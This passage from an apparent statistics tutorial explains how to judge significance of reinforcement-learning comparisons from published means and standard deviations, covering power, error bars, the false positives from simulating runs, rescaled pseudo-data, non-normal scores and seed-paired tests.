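These figures treat the pilot's results as the true values. The 95% interval for the pilot gap runs from about −360 to 3130, so the true gap could easily have been half as large, and detecting it would have required four times as many runs. It is better to calculate power for the smallest gap that would matter in practice.

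The pilot SDs are uncertain too. In a simulation, Colas and colleagues found that an SD estimated from five runs is about 6% too low on average, and an estimate 40% too low is not unusual. For a true gap of 0.9 SDs, a 40% underestimate would lead a researcher to plan seven runs per algorithm when 17 are needed. They recommend estimating the SDs from at least 20 runs and then using more runs than the formula requires.

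The same reasoning lets a reader estimate from a published table how large a gap an experiment could detect. The smallest true gap that an experiment can detect with about 80% power is roughly 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. For the ten-run comparison, that is 2.8 × 574, or about 1600 points. If the true gap were 1000 points, which is more than a quarter of the action-noise version's mean score, an experiment of this size would miss it more than 60% of the time.

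### Error bars and bold type

A difference can be significant even when the error bars overlap, so the many readers who check for overlap instead of running the test can be misled. In the DDPG comparison, the 95% interval runs from 2913 to 4467 for action noise and from 4283 to 6363 for parameter noise. The intervals overlap by nearly 200 points, yet the difference is significant (p = 0.011).

The overlap rule is too strict because it adds the two standard errors, but the standard error of a difference is the square root of the sum of their squares. If both standard errors are 300, their sum is 600, but the standard error of the difference is about 424. The sum is too large because it is very unlikely that both means are off by a large amount in the directions that would close the gap.

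The rule can be too lenient for other kinds of error bars. The table gives the two-sided p-value when the error bars of two algorithms with equal SDs just touch.

| Error bars | 3 runs each | 5 runs each | 10 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| ± one SE | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| ± one SD | 0.07 | 0.013 | 0.0003 |
| 95% interval | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.005 |

A gap between two 95% confidence intervals is strong evidence of a difference. A gap between two standard-error bars is very weak evidence, and overlap between standard-deviation bars means little without the number of runs.

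Colas and colleagues open their paper with a plot comparing DDPG with itself, in which the 95% intervals barely overlap. Welch's test also gave a false positive on this comparison, so the example is not a reason to replace the plot with a test.

Some tables bold the best mean and every other mean within one SD of it, which can lead readers to treat all the bold entries as tied. This rule does not account for the number of runs. The following table shows, again for equal SDs, how large a gap must be to be significant at the 0.05 level, and the p-value when the gap is exactly one SD.

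| Runs per algorithm | Smallest significant gap | p-value for a gap of one SD |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.27 SDs | 0.29 |
| 5 | 1.46 SDs | 0.15 |
| 9 | 1.00 SD | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.64 SDs | 0.003 |

The rule agrees with the t-test only at nine runs. With three or five runs, an algorithm can be left unbolded even though its gap from the winner could easily be due to chance. With 20, an algorithm can be bolded alongside the winner even though a test would show a clear difference between them. The rule also uses only the winner's SD, so the same gap can count as a tie or a loss depending on which algorithm wins.

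If each method has only one score, the gap has to be larger still. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) derived a threshold for benchmarks of sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activity into interpretable parts. Chanin estimated the SD by evaluating the same autoencoder five times with different seeds. Two single scores have to differ by 2.776 × √2, or about 3.93, SDs to be significant at the 0.05 level. The 2.776 is the t-multiplier for five repeats, and the √2 accounts for variation in both scores. On one metric with a mean score of 0.094, the threshold was 0.083. The same 3.93-SD threshold would apply to two RL algorithms with one training run each if the SD came from five separately trained agents and was about the same for both algorithms.

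## Simulating runs from assumed normal distributions

The direct test needs only six numbers, but most statistical functions expect a list of scores for each algorithm. A reader who has only a table might generate these lists by drawing random numbers from normal distributions with the published means and SDs, then test those. The draws add random noise to the published results without recovering the original scores, and a t-test on them gives far too many false positives.

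### The procedure

1. Choose m, the number of artificial run scores per algorithm.
2. Draw m scores for each algorithm from a normal distribution with that algorithm's published mean and SD.
3. Run an independent t-test on the two lists and take its p-value as the result.

The table does not determine m. The number of real runs, n, is the natural choice, but someone used to simulations might pick 1,000, because large simulations are usually more accurate than small ones.

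Simulating runs is not necessary to get a p-value. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), for example, computes the p-values in its tables from each method's mean and SD with a standard two-sample t-test.

### What redrawing does to a result

In the ten-run DDPG comparison by Colas and colleagues, the direct Welch's test gives a p-value of 0.011. If a reader instead tests ten simulated scores per algorithm, drawn from normal distributions with the published means and SDs, the p-value changes with every redraw. About a quarter of redraws give a p-value above 0.05, and nearly one in five gives a p-value below 0.001. The middle 80% of the p-values run from about 0.0003 to 0.14.

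The p-values vary this much because ten draws rarely have the same mean as the distribution they came from. The published gap is 1633 points, but the simulated gap varies around it with a standard error of 574. In about a third of simulations, the gap is below 1059 or above 2207.

This also lets a reader rerun the simulation until it gives the result they want. The five-run pilot from the same study has a direct p-value of 0.10, yet roughly a third of redraws with five scores per algorithm are significant. Someone who tries five seeds for the simulation has more than an 85% chance of getting at least one significant result.

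Repeating the simulation thousands of times and reporting the share of significant redraws removes the luck of a single draw but adds no new information. With m = n, this share is the power the experiment would have if the published means and SDs were exactly true, and the published t and degrees of freedom very nearly determine it. A result with a direct p-value of exactly 0.05 is significant in about half of redraws, and the DDPG result, with a direct p-value of 0.011, is significant in about three quarters.

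Raising m also makes results more similar across redraws, which can be mistaken for reliability. With 50 draws per algorithm, the pilot's standard error falls from 745 to 236 points, and a typical redraw has a t of about 5.9 and a p-value below one in a million. But the redraws all estimate the gap between the two published means, and the error in those means still depends on five training runs per algorithm.

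### The false-positive rate

Suppose two algorithms have the same true mean and the same SD, σ, and researchers train each of them n times. The gap between the published means varies from one experiment to the next, with variance 2σ²/n. A reader then draws m scores per algorithm. The simulated gap varies around the published gap with variance 2σ²/m. The two sources of variation are independent, so the variance of the simulated gap around zero, the true gap, is

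2σ²/n + 2σ²/m.

The t-test can account only for the variation among the m draws, so it uses 2σ²/m as the variance. Dividing the actual variance by this gives the variance of the test statistic, which is 1 + m/n when it should be 1.

A 5% test rejects the null hypothesis when the statistic is beyond 1.96 in either direction. If Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, the simulated test rejects a true null hypothesis with probability

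2[1 − Φ(1.96/√(1 + m/n))].

| Draws per real run (m/n) | False-positive rate | Expected false positives in 20 comparisons with no true difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11% | 2.2 |
| 1 | 17% | 3.3 |
| 2 | 26% | 5.2 |
| 10 | 55% | 11 |
| 100 | 85% | 17 |

This large-sample approximation treats the published SDs as the true ones and uses the normal curve instead of the t-distribution, so the exact rates for three or five runs differ somewhat. The algorithms can have different SDs, as long as m/n is the same for both.

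The rate approaches 100% as m grows, because with enough draws any gap between two published means, however small, becomes significant. This is the same mistake as entering 1,000 episodes from ten trained agents as 1,000 runs, except that the episodes provide some information about the agents and the simulated scores provide none.

Dividing the test statistic by √(1 + m/n), where n is the number of real runs per algorithm and m is the number of simulated draws, would return the false-positive rate to about 5%. The noise from the draws would still reduce power, making the corrected test about as powerful as a direct test with nm/(n + m) real runs. With ten real runs per algorithm, that is five runs for ten draws and 9.9 for 1,000 draws. More draws bring the corrected test's power closer to that of a direct test on all ten runs, but never above it.

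### Rescaling the draws to match the table

The noise disappears if the artificial scores have exactly the published mean and SD. An analyst can ensure this by drawing n scores, subtracting their own mean, dividing by their own SD, multiplying by the published SD and adding the published mean. A t-test depends only on the means, SDs and number of scores, so it gives the same result as a t-test computed directly from the published statistics.

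```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.stats import ttest_ind

rng = np.random.default_rng()

def matched(mean, sd, n):
    x = rng.normal(size=n)
    return mean + sd * (x - x.mean()) / x.std(ddof=1)

ttest_ind(matched(5323, 1454, 10),
          matched(3690, 1086, 10), equal_var=False)
```

This code gives a t of 2.85 and a p-value of 0.011 every time, although the individual scores differ on each call. Without `ddof=1`, NumPy would compute the population SD, making the SDs of the artificial scores about 5% too large and lowering t to 2.70. The number of draws must equal the number of real runs, because rescaling 1,000 draws would bring back the false positives.

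Medical statisticians use the same method to combine clinical studies when they cannot get the patients' data. Papadimitropoulou, Stijnen and colleagues (2019), in *One‐stage random effects meta‐analysis using linear mixed models*, call the artificial scores "pseudo IPD", for individual participant data. They create these scores because standard software for linear mixed models takes one row per patient as input. Such models can let a treatment's effect and the spread of outcomes differ between studies. Under the normal model, a group's mean, SD and size contain all the information the model uses, so any dataset that matches them gives the same estimates as the real one.

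The starting values do not have to be random. Papadimitropoulou and colleagues point out that one score of 1 and the rest 0 would work. After rescaling, the ten action-noise runs become one score of 6781 and nine of 3347, and the parameter-noise runs become one of 9461 and nine of 4863. These scores do not look like real training results, but Welch's test still gives a p-value of 0.011.

Papadimitropoulou, Stijnen and colleagues checked the approach against real patient data in a follow-up paper, *Meta‐analysis of continuous outcomes* (2020). They generated artificial patients from the summaries of ten trials of blood-pressure drugs, which had 28,851 patients in total. The artificial data gave an average benefit of 10.17 mmHg with a standard error of 0.93, matching an earlier analysis of the actual patients.

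For a single comparison between two RL algorithms, rescaling gives the same p-value as the formula but takes more steps. It is useful when a reader wants to fit a larger model, for example to several papers' results on the same task, and the software accepts only individual scores.

### Rank tests and paired tests on simulated runs

Rescaling preserves the mean and SD, so it works only for analyses that use just those two values. A rank test depends on the order of the individual scores, which the table does not contain.

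The Mann–Whitney test, for instance, ranks all runs of both algorithms together and checks whether one algorithm's runs tend to rank higher. Both rows below match the DDPG means and SDs.

| Action-noise scores | Parameter-noise scores | Welch p-value | Mann–Whitney p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| nine of 3347, one of 6781 | one of 1185, nine of 5783 | 0.011 | 0.015 |
| one of 599, nine of 4033 | nine of 4863, one of 9461 | 0.011 | 0.00001 |

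Every parameter-noise run beats every action-noise run in the second row, but not in the first. A reader who draws runs from normal distributions is choosing one of many patterns that fit the table, and the result of the rank test depends on that choice.

Researchers often use rank tests because they doubt that the scores are normal. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026), a study of RL agents that can consult an expert, applied the Mann–Whitney test to real scores from 50 or 100 seeds per method. On two of its tasks, some runs crashed early and scored far below the rest, and on one of these, the SAC algorithm's scores formed several clusters. Normal draws with the same means and SDs would have neither feature. They can also include impossible scores. For example, if a success rate is reported as 95 ± 15%, 37% of the simulated runs would be above 100%.

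A seed-paired test has a different problem, because its result depends on the seed correlation. If a reader draws the two lists independently and pairs them row by row, the true correlation is zero. With ten pairs, the correlation in the draws will still often be 0.3 or more in either direction by chance, which shifts the paired p-value.

Papadimitropoulou and colleagues (2020) show how to create pairs with any chosen correlation, which they needed for each patient's measurements before and after treatment. Studies rarely report that correlation, so for a set of sleep-apnoea trials they repeated the analysis with values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and the estimated benefit hardly changed. If the runs of the two DDPG versions had been paired, their p-value would depend much more on the correlation the reader assumed. It would be 0.019 with a correlation of 0 and below 0.0001 with a correlation of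 0.9.

The same objection applies to counting wins. *Endpoint Replay* (2026) used a sign test on 120 pairs of real returns, from 12 Atari games with ten seeds each. A reader could simulate 120 pairs from a table, but the means, SDs and assumed normal distributions would already determine the chance of each win. With the DDPG numbers, a simulated run with parameter noise beats one with action noise 82% of the time. A sign test would only confirm that 82% is more than half, and the reader could reach any significance level by simulating enough pairs.

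Working out which conclusions hold without the missing pairs is more honest than simulating runs. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) derives two cutoffs for the gap between two robot policies when papers publish only their overall scores. It calls a gap "inconclusive" if those scores are not enough to determine whether the gap is significant.

### Planning an experiment

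Simulation is a good way to choose the number of runs before an experiment. The simulated scores then represent future runs under stated assumptions, and the result is an estimate of the test's power, not evidence about which existing algorithm is better.

The researcher assumes a true gap between the algorithms and an SD for each, draws a complete set of runs, applies the planned test, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of significant results estimates the power. *Simulating the Power of Statistical Tests* (2021) gives short R programs for this. One example is a listening experiment meant to detect a difference of 4 Hz between two groups with SDs of 10 Hz. The program draws 115 scores for one group and 90 for the other, runs a t-test, and repeats the process 2,000 times. The estimated power is about 81%, with a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. More repetitions would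 make the estimate more precise without changing the power itself.

For normal scores and a simple t-test, a simulation gives nearly the same answer as the formula in the previous section. A simulation is more useful when the plan has complications the formula ignores. For example, it can account for uncertainty in a pilot's SD by drawing a different plausible SD for each simulated experiment. After a five-run pilot, the 95% interval for the true SD runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed SD.

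A simulation can also draw scores from a distribution other than the normal. On the MountainCar task described earlier, each run either solved the task or failed. Suppose one algorithm solves such a task in 90% of runs and another in 50%, each is run five times, and a run scores 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the scores are simulated from normal distributions with the same means and SDs, a two-sided Welch's test has about 25% power. With scores of 0 and 1, the test is significant only when one algorithm has at least four more successes than the other, which happens 12% of the time. (This counts five successes against none as significant, although Welch's formula then divides by zero.) A researcher who assumed normal scores would therefore overestimate the power by a factor of about two.

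*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) uses simulation in this way to check its formula for power. It first draws the differences between seeds from a normal distribution. It then draws them from a distribution with much heavier tails and from a skewed one, and finds cases where the power departs from the formula.

Earlier runs can sometimes help justify assuming a normal distribution. Bjarnason and colleagues assumed normally distributed success rates in their power analysis of coding agents, then tested that assumption on 12 groups of ten evaluations. One group departed significantly from normality, which would happen in at least one group about 46% of the time even if all the data were normal. But the researchers acknowledge that ten scores are too few to detect moderate departures. The scores also came from repeated evaluations of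 the same agents, so they only weakly support assuming that scores from separate training runs are normally distributed.

### Checking a method against a known answer

Simulation can also measure how well a statistical method works, because the researcher knows the correct answer. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide*, Colas and colleagues drew scores from normal, skewed and two-peaked distributions, all scaled to a mean of 0 and an SD of 1. To measure false positives, they gave the two algorithms the same true mean and counted how often each test found a difference in 1,000 simulated experiments. To measure power, they shifted one distribution by a known amount and repeated the count.

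The assumed means and SDs can come from a published table. In *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) compared methods for ranking agents from as few scores as possible. They took a table with the means and SDs of eight players, including a human expert and a random player, on 57 Atari games, and set up a normal distribution for each player and game. Whenever a ranking method needed a score, they drew one from the corresponding distribution. They used the simulated scores to test which method would recover the ranking fastest if the table were accurate, not as new evidence about the agents.

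Which method ranked the agents best depended on the simulated scores. When Lanctot and colleagues invented the means and gave every score the same SD, averaging each agent's scores was among the best methods. When they used the Atari table, averaging was the worst. Its average error in identifying and ordering the top three was 0.242, compared with 0.019 for the best method, which uses wins and losses within each game. Even when simulation is sound, more than one set of assumptions is worth trying.

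### Carrying uncertainty into an aggregate score

Many papers summarise a benchmark with one number, such as an average or median across tasks. A reader can use simulation to find out how uncertain that number is.

For each algorithm and task, the simulation draws a plausible true mean by adding random error to the published mean. The error should be scaled by the SE, not the SD, because the simulation models uncertainty in the mean. If the number of runs, n, is small, the error should follow a t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The simulation then calculates each algorithm's aggregate and records the difference. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form an approximate 95% interval for the true difference.

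The width of this interval comes from the published standard errors, so more repetitions estimate its endpoints more precisely but do not narrow it. In the simulate-then-test procedure, by contrast, extra draws shrink the standard error even though no one has trained another agent.

An average across tasks doesn't require simulation. If the errors are independent, its standard error is the square root of the sum of the tasks' squared standard errors, divided by the number of tasks. Simulation is more useful for medians and ranks, which have no simple formula. Simulated win counts should be interpreted carefully because the simulation adds noise to means that are already noisy. If one algorithm leads on all 20 tasks by one standard error of the difference, its simulated win count averages only about 17.

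*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) describes a related method that requires the individual results. The method resamples the test questions within each task, recalculates the aggregate each time, and takes percentiles of those aggregates. The same resamples give intervals for a model's rank and for the difference between two models. The method does not account for variation between training runs.

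Agarwal and colleagues resample runs within each task and recommend the interquartile mean (IQM), the average of the middle half of all run scores across the benchmark. A table of means does not show which runs belong to the middle half, so estimating an IQM from it would again require simulating runs from an assumed distribution. *ANCHOR* (2026), on agents that continue to learn after training on stored data, reports IQMs for six tasks and states that it did not reconstruct its intervals from rounded task means and standard errors. Its method has an IQM success rate of 0.993, with a 95% interval from 0.981 to 1.000. Normal draws centred so close to the maximum would give many simulated runs a success rate above 1.

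## How training runs break the test's assumptions

A t-test gives the same p-value from published means and SDs as from the individual run scores, but that p-value is accurate only if the scores meet the test's assumptions. RL scores often don't, because some runs fail completely, others reach the maximum score, and one algorithm's scores may vary far more than another's.

### What the test assumes and what runs do

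Welch's test assumes that each algorithm's runs are independent random samples and that its scores follow a normal distribution.

Researchers break the sampling assumption when they choose which runs to report, and no test can correct for this afterwards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* cites papers that reported only the best few of several runs.

Unequal variances are common but do less harm, because Welch's test allows for them. In the same paper's Hopper results, the 95% interval for TRPO ran from 2854 to 3076, while DDPG's was about eight times as wide, from 607 to 2370.

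Normality matters less as the number of runs grows, because the mean of many independent scores is close to normal for almost any distribution of scores. With few runs, the shape of the distribution can matter a lot. The early crashes and clustered scores in *When (and How) to Trust the Expert*, described in the previous section, show how far from normal it can be. In one of that study's tasks, a simulated aircraft follows a circle for a maximum return of 10,000. With 100 runs per method, the middle half of the runs averaged between 9,291 and 9,651 for four of the five methods that consult an expert controller. These averages are so close to the maximum that only low scores can be far from them, so the long tail is on the low side. SAC, the method with the clustered scores, trains without the expert and averaged −6,099 on the same measure.

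### Two sets of runs with the same summary

These invented sets of five scores have the same mean and SD.

| Algorithm | Run scores | Mean ± SD | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 360, 880, 900, 920, 940 | 800 ± 247 | 900 |
| B | 480, 660, 800, 940, 1120 | 800 ± 247 | 800 |

Algorithm A usually scores about 900 but failed once, while algorithm B is erratic. Suppose algorithm C scored 850, 855, 860, 865 and 870. Welch's test gives a p-value of 0.62 for both A against C and B against C. When every run of one algorithm is compared with every run of the other, A beats C in 20 of the 25 pairings, but B beats C in only 10. Someone who can detect a failed run and train again would probably prefer A to C, even though C has the higher mean. The published means and standard deviations don't show this difference between A and B.

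### How occasional failures cause false positives

Failures can also make the p-value wrong. Suppose 80% of A's runs score around 910, with an SD of 26, and the other 20% collapse to 360, so A's true mean is 800. Algorithm D always scores around 800, also with an SD of 26. The true means are equal, so any significant difference is a false positive.

With five runs, there is a 33% chance that none of A's runs collapses. When that happens, A's sample mean is 110 points too high, its SD is far too small, and Welch's test typically gives a p-value of about 0.0002. If scores were normally distributed, the sample mean and SD would be independent, so these two errors would not tend to occur together.

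| Runs per algorithm | Chance that no run of A collapses | False-positive rate at the 0.05 level |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | about 33% |
| 10 | 11% | about 11% |
| 20 | 1% | about 8% |

With 20 runs, most false positives come from samples with a single collapse. Nearly all the false positives in the table favour A, the unreliable algorithm.

The problem disappears if both algorithms collapse equally often. When one sample has no collapses and the other has several, the collapses lower the second sample's mean but also raise its SD, which keeps t small. When A is compared with itself, using five runs per sample, the false-positive rate is only about 1%.

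### Splitting one algorithm's runs into two groups

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* gave an early demonstration that five runs can mislead. The researchers trained TRPO ten times on Half-Cheetah, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The two groups' average learning curves were clearly separate, and a t-test gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016, although both groups came from the same algorithm.

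Those figures are averages over all of training. They cannot come from a single Welch's test on one score per run, because a t of 9.09 with five runs per group would give a p-value of 0.0008 or less. The result also depends on how the runs are split. Ten runs can form two groups of five in 126 ways, and putting the five best runs in one group typically gives a p-value of around 0.01 even when the scores are normally distributed. The experiment shows how different two sets of five runs can look, but one split cannot show how often a t-test gives a wrong result.

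### Measuring the error rates of six tests

Colas and colleagues measured those error rates in *A Hitchhiker's Guide*, using the previous section's simulations with 2 to 100 runs per algorithm. They compared Student's and Welch's t-tests, the Mann–Whitney test, a "ranked t-test" (a t-test on the ranks of the scores), a bootstrap test, and a permutation test, which repeatedly reshuffles the algorithm labels among the runs. In some simulations they doubled one algorithm's SD.

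| Scores compared | False positives, Welch | False positives, Mann–Whitney |
|---|---|---|
| Two normal distributions, equal or unequal SDs | near 5% | near 5% |
| Two two-peaked distributions, one with twice the SD | near 5%, somewhat higher below ten runs | above 10% for most numbers of runs |
| Two skewed distributions, one with twice the SD | about 7%, even with 50 runs | 5% or less above ten runs |
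| A normal distribution and a skewed one with twice the SD | about 10%, even with many runs | far above 5%, rising with more runs |

The skewed distribution was log-normal, which has a long tail of high scores. RL scores near a ceiling have a tail of low scores instead, but reflecting a distribution doesn't change a two-sided test's error rate.

The Mann–Whitney results depend partly on what counts as an error. Colas and colleagues counted a rejection as false if the medians were equal, but the test measures how often a run of one algorithm beats a run of the other. One algorithm can win more often even when the medians are equal, if the two distributions have different shapes. Mann–Whitney did better than Welch's test when both algorithms had skewed scores with equal SDs. With 20 runs each and a true gap of half an SD, it detected the difference 63% of the time, compared with 40% for Welch's.

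The bootstrap test produced too many false positives unless each algorithm had more than 40 runs. The ranked t-test and the permutation test produced too many with fewer than five runs each. With three runs each, the ranked t-test gives a significant result whenever all three runs of one algorithm beat all three of the other, which happens by chance 10% of the time. The permutation test's false positives look like a coding problem. With three runs each, its smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10, so a correct version could never give a significant result at the 0.05 level. The study's version did so in 12% of simulations with a true gap of half a standard deviation.

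Colas and colleagues also trained SAC and TD3 192 times each on Half-Cheetah and drew smaller samples from these real scores. SAC's mean was 0.93 SDs higher, and TD3's SD was 15% larger. After the researchers shifted the scores to remove the true difference, only the ranked t-test showed a small increase in false positives.

According to the paper, detecting the difference between SAC and TD3 with 80% power takes 10 to 15 runs per algorithm for tests of means and 15 to 20 for tests of medians. These figures are probably swapped. In the table behind them, the rank tests have some power with two runs per algorithm, although they can never reach significance with so few, and the t-tests have none. If the columns are switched, Welch's test needs 15 to 20 runs, which agrees with the power formula's result of roughly 19.

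They recommend Welch's test with a threshold stricter than 0.05, such as 0.01, and about 20 runs to detect a gap of one SD. The stricter threshold makes sense for the moderate skew in their simulations, where a nominal 5% test gave false positives up to about 10% of the time. It would barely help in the comparison of A and D with five or ten runs, where the false positives have p-values far below 0.01.

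### When a rank test and a t-test disagree

With 100 runs per method, Welch's test would have been a reasonable alternative to the Mann–Whitney test in *When (and How) to Trust the Expert*, because the means are close to normally distributed at that sample size. The more important difference is how much weight a crash gets. A rank test treats a crashed run as one low rank, however low its score. The study's main summary, the interquartile mean, drops the lowest quarter of runs, so it ignores crashes if fewer than a quarter of runs crash. Welch's test compares means, which reflect how low each crashed run scored, as a user who cannot retrain after a failure would want.

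The choice of test can also decide whether a result is significant. *The Latent Bridge* (Li and Shi, 2026) compared two ways for a slow reasoning model to guide a fast game-playing model, by writing text or by passing it learned vectors. On Ms. Pac-Man, the vectors raised the mean score by 57%, from 401 to 628, but the scores with vectors fell into two clusters. The Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks, gave a p-value of 0.01, while Welch's test, which compares means, gave 0.06. The paper counts this as a significant win based on the Mann–Whitney test, but the evidence for the 57% increase in the mean is weaker.

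### Checking for normality with ten scores

Researchers sometimes test for normality before choosing a t-test. Bjarnason and colleagues applied the Shapiro–Wilk test to their 12 groups of ten coding-agent evaluations, and 11 groups passed at the 0.05 level. The other group had a p-value of 0.016, a mean of 31.4% and an SD of 1.0 points. Its best evaluation was one point above the mean and its worst was 2.6 points below, so that one bad evaluation accounted for about three quarters of the variance.

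Such a test can miss even a severe departure from normality. If 10% of an algorithm's runs collapse, a sample of ten runs will include no collapse 35% of the time, and no test can detect a failure missing from the sample. The coding agents' success rates were also more likely to look normal than scores from separate training runs. Each rate averages 500 tasks, so bad luck on one task barely changes it, whereas bad luck early in training can ruin a whole run.

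### Comparisons of three runs

Three runs are too few to usefully check the shape of the distribution. *DEBATE2CREATE* (2026) uses language models to design the bodies and reward functions of simulated robots, and trains a controller for each design with RL. It repeats the whole search with three seeds. On Walker2D, a two-legged robot, the best designs scored 1.18, 1.22 and 1.69 times as much as the standard robot. The 1.69 could be a lucky outlier or a sign that the method often does that well.

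The mean ratio across the three searches is 1.36, with a 95% interval from 0.66 to 2.07. Because the interval includes 1, these searches alone do not establish that the method beats the standard robot on average. The researchers also trained the best design five more times, which gave 13,062 ± 1,198 against 9,596 ± 429 for the standard robot. Welch's test gives a p-value of about 0.002 for that difference. This is good evidence that this particular design is better, but the evidence for the search method still comes from only three runs.

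The paper rightly describes its p-values as exploratory, since several do not match the published scores. For the comparison with Bayesian optimization, an automatic search over body shapes, it reports 0.0073 on Walker2D and 0.0315 on Half-Cheetah, but Welch's test on the individual scores gives about 0.014 and 0.007.

It relies instead on an effect size called Hedges' g, which is the gap between the two means, measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. With three runs per algorithm, g is t multiplied by 0.65, so it cannot make up for having so few runs.

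### Cells with an SD of zero

On Walker2D, Bayesian optimization scored 0.00 in all three searches because its robots could not walk. Welch's t-test is undefined only when both SDs are zero, so it can still be computed here, although *DEBATE2CREATE* calls it undefined. With one SD at zero, it tests whether the other algorithm's mean differs from a fixed number, with two degrees of freedom for three runs.

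The calculation works, but it treats the SD of zero as certain. A method that produces a walking robot half the time would still fail in all three runs in one experiment out of eight, so an SD of zero from three runs does not show that the method always fails.

An SD of zero can also mean that the same result was counted several times. Li and Shi tested each system on 12 episodes per game, not on 12 training runs. On Q*bert, one version scored 125 ± 0 with text and 50 ± 0 with vectors. The Mann–Whitney test gives p < 0.001, but Li and Shi acknowledge that this p-value is mechanical, because the agent always took its most probable action and so repeated the same game 12 times. When they had the agent sample actions according to their probabilities instead, vectors scored higher, at 250 ± 156 compared with 88 ± 65 for text (p ≈ 0.006).

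Their general rule is to claim no p-value when both SDs are zero, which is sound, and to use Mann–Whitney when only one is. Switching to Mann–Whitney is not enough, because it also treats 12 identical games as 12 independent observations.

### What a reader can still learn from the summary

Despite these failures, Welch's test is a reasonable default. In simulations by Colas and colleagues, its false-positive rate stayed close to 5% for normal scores with equal or unequal SDs, and for a normal distribution against a two-peaked one with the same SD. It also performed well on the real SAC and TD3 scores. Their conclusion warns of high false-positive rates with fewer than five runs, but their tables suggest low rates for normal scores. With three runs per algorithm, Welch's test detected a true gap of half an SD only 4.6% of the time, which is below the 5% false-positive rate it is allowed.

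The test is most trustworthy when the two algorithms are likely to fail in similar ways, such as two variants of one method with similar SDs. It is less trustworthy when one algorithm is steady and the other is volatile. Similar published SDs are only a rough guide, because an algorithm that sometimes collapses can have a small SD if none of the sampled runs collapsed.

The published mean and SD also limit how low any single run can have scored. No score can be more than (n − 1)/√n SDs from the mean of n runs, which is 1.15 SDs for three runs, 1.79 for five and 2.85 for ten. In the DDPG comparison from earlier sections, the ten action-noise runs had a mean of 3690 and an SD of 1086, so none of them scored below about 599. If scores have known limits, an SD close to its maximum means that the runs fall into two clusters. For example, a success rate of 80 ± 44.7% from five runs must come from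 four runs at 100% and one at 0%.

A reader who worries about unseen failures can add an imaginary one. If n runs have mean m and SD s, adding a run with score x changes the mean to (nm + x)/(n + 1) and the variance to

((n − 1)s² + n(x − m)²/(n + 1)) / n.

Ten runs of DDPG with parameter noise scored 5323 ± 1454, and the difference from action noise had a p-value of 0.011. An eleventh parameter-noise run with a score of 0 would change the score to 4839 ± 2116 and raise the p-value to 0.13. The published result therefore depends on such failures being rare, and ten runs are too few to show that they are.

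## Pairing runs by seed and the correlation a results table omits

Welch's test treats the two algorithms' runs as independent. If the researchers trained both algorithms from the same seeds, a test on the differences within each seed can be much more sensitive. The gain in sensitivity depends on the seed correlation, ρ, which a table of means and SDs does not give. A reader can still calculate the paired result for each plausible value of ρ.

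### The variance of a paired difference

Suppose both algorithms have n runs, and run i of each starts from seed i. Call the scores Aᵢ and Bᵢ, and their difference Dᵢ = Aᵢ − Bᵢ. The average difference is m₁ − m₂, the same gap that Welch's test uses, but its uncertainty now comes from the spread of the differences. The distance of each difference from the average is

Dᵢ − (m₁ − m₂) = (Aᵢ − m₁) − (Bᵢ − m₂).

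Square both sides, add up over the seeds and divide by n − 1. The two squared terms on the right become s₁² and s₂². The cross term is minus twice the covariance of the scores, which equals ρs₁s₂. The variance of the differences is therefore

s_D² = s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂.

The paired t-test divides the gap by s_D/√n and uses n − 1 degrees of freedom.

In the invented five-seed example from the first section, the two algorithms' scores have variances of 202.5 and 194.5 and a correlation of 0.998. Subtracting the cross term, 396, from the sum of the variances leaves a variance of 1 for the per-seed differences. Reversing the order of B's scores changes the correlation to −0.998 and the variance of the differences to 793.

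A table gives every term in the formula except ρ. If a paper also prints the SD of the differences, a reader can run the paired test directly, and can recover the correlation as

ρ = (s₁² + s₂² − s_D²) / (2s₁s₂).

Even if a table omits the correlation ρ, it still limits s_D, the standard deviation of the paired differences. Because ρ lies between −1 and 1, s_D must lie between |s₁ − s₂| and s₁ + s₂. If the difference in means is significant with s_D at its largest, it would be significant under every possible pairing, and if it is not significant with s_D at its smallest, no pairing would make it so. The lower limit is seldom useful, because two similar SDs allow s_D to be close to zero.

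### Trying a range of correlations

Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG over ten runs each and found a gap of 1633, with SDs of 1086 and 1454. Suppose the two versions had shared their ten seeds.

| Seed correlation | SD of the differences | t (9 degrees of freedom) | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2540 | 2.03 | 0.073 |
| −0.5 | 2207 | 2.34 | 0.044 |
| 0 | 1815 | 2.85 | 0.019 |
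| 0.5 | 1309 | 3.94 | 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 672 | 7.69 | 0.00003 |

This is a sensitivity analysis, in which the reader repeats a calculation with different values of the unknown quantity to see whether the conclusion changes. The paired result is significant at the 0.05 level for any correlation above about −0.61. A correlation more negative than that would be surprising, so the conclusion at that level is fairly safe. Significance at the 0.01 level requires a correlation above about 0.24, which is harder to assume.

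The result of the five-run pilot from the same study is more sensitive to the assumed correlation. Its gap of 1382 has a Welch p-value of 0.10, and a paired test would be significant only with a correlation above about 0.58, so a reader would report a significant difference after assuming 0.7 but not 0.5.

The correlations at which the conclusion changes are more useful than a p-value at one chosen correlation, because readers can judge whether the required correlation is plausible. Papadimitropoulou and colleagues could use only three nearby values in their sleep-apnoea trials because the result hardly changed. For RL seeds, the range of correlations tested should normally include zero.

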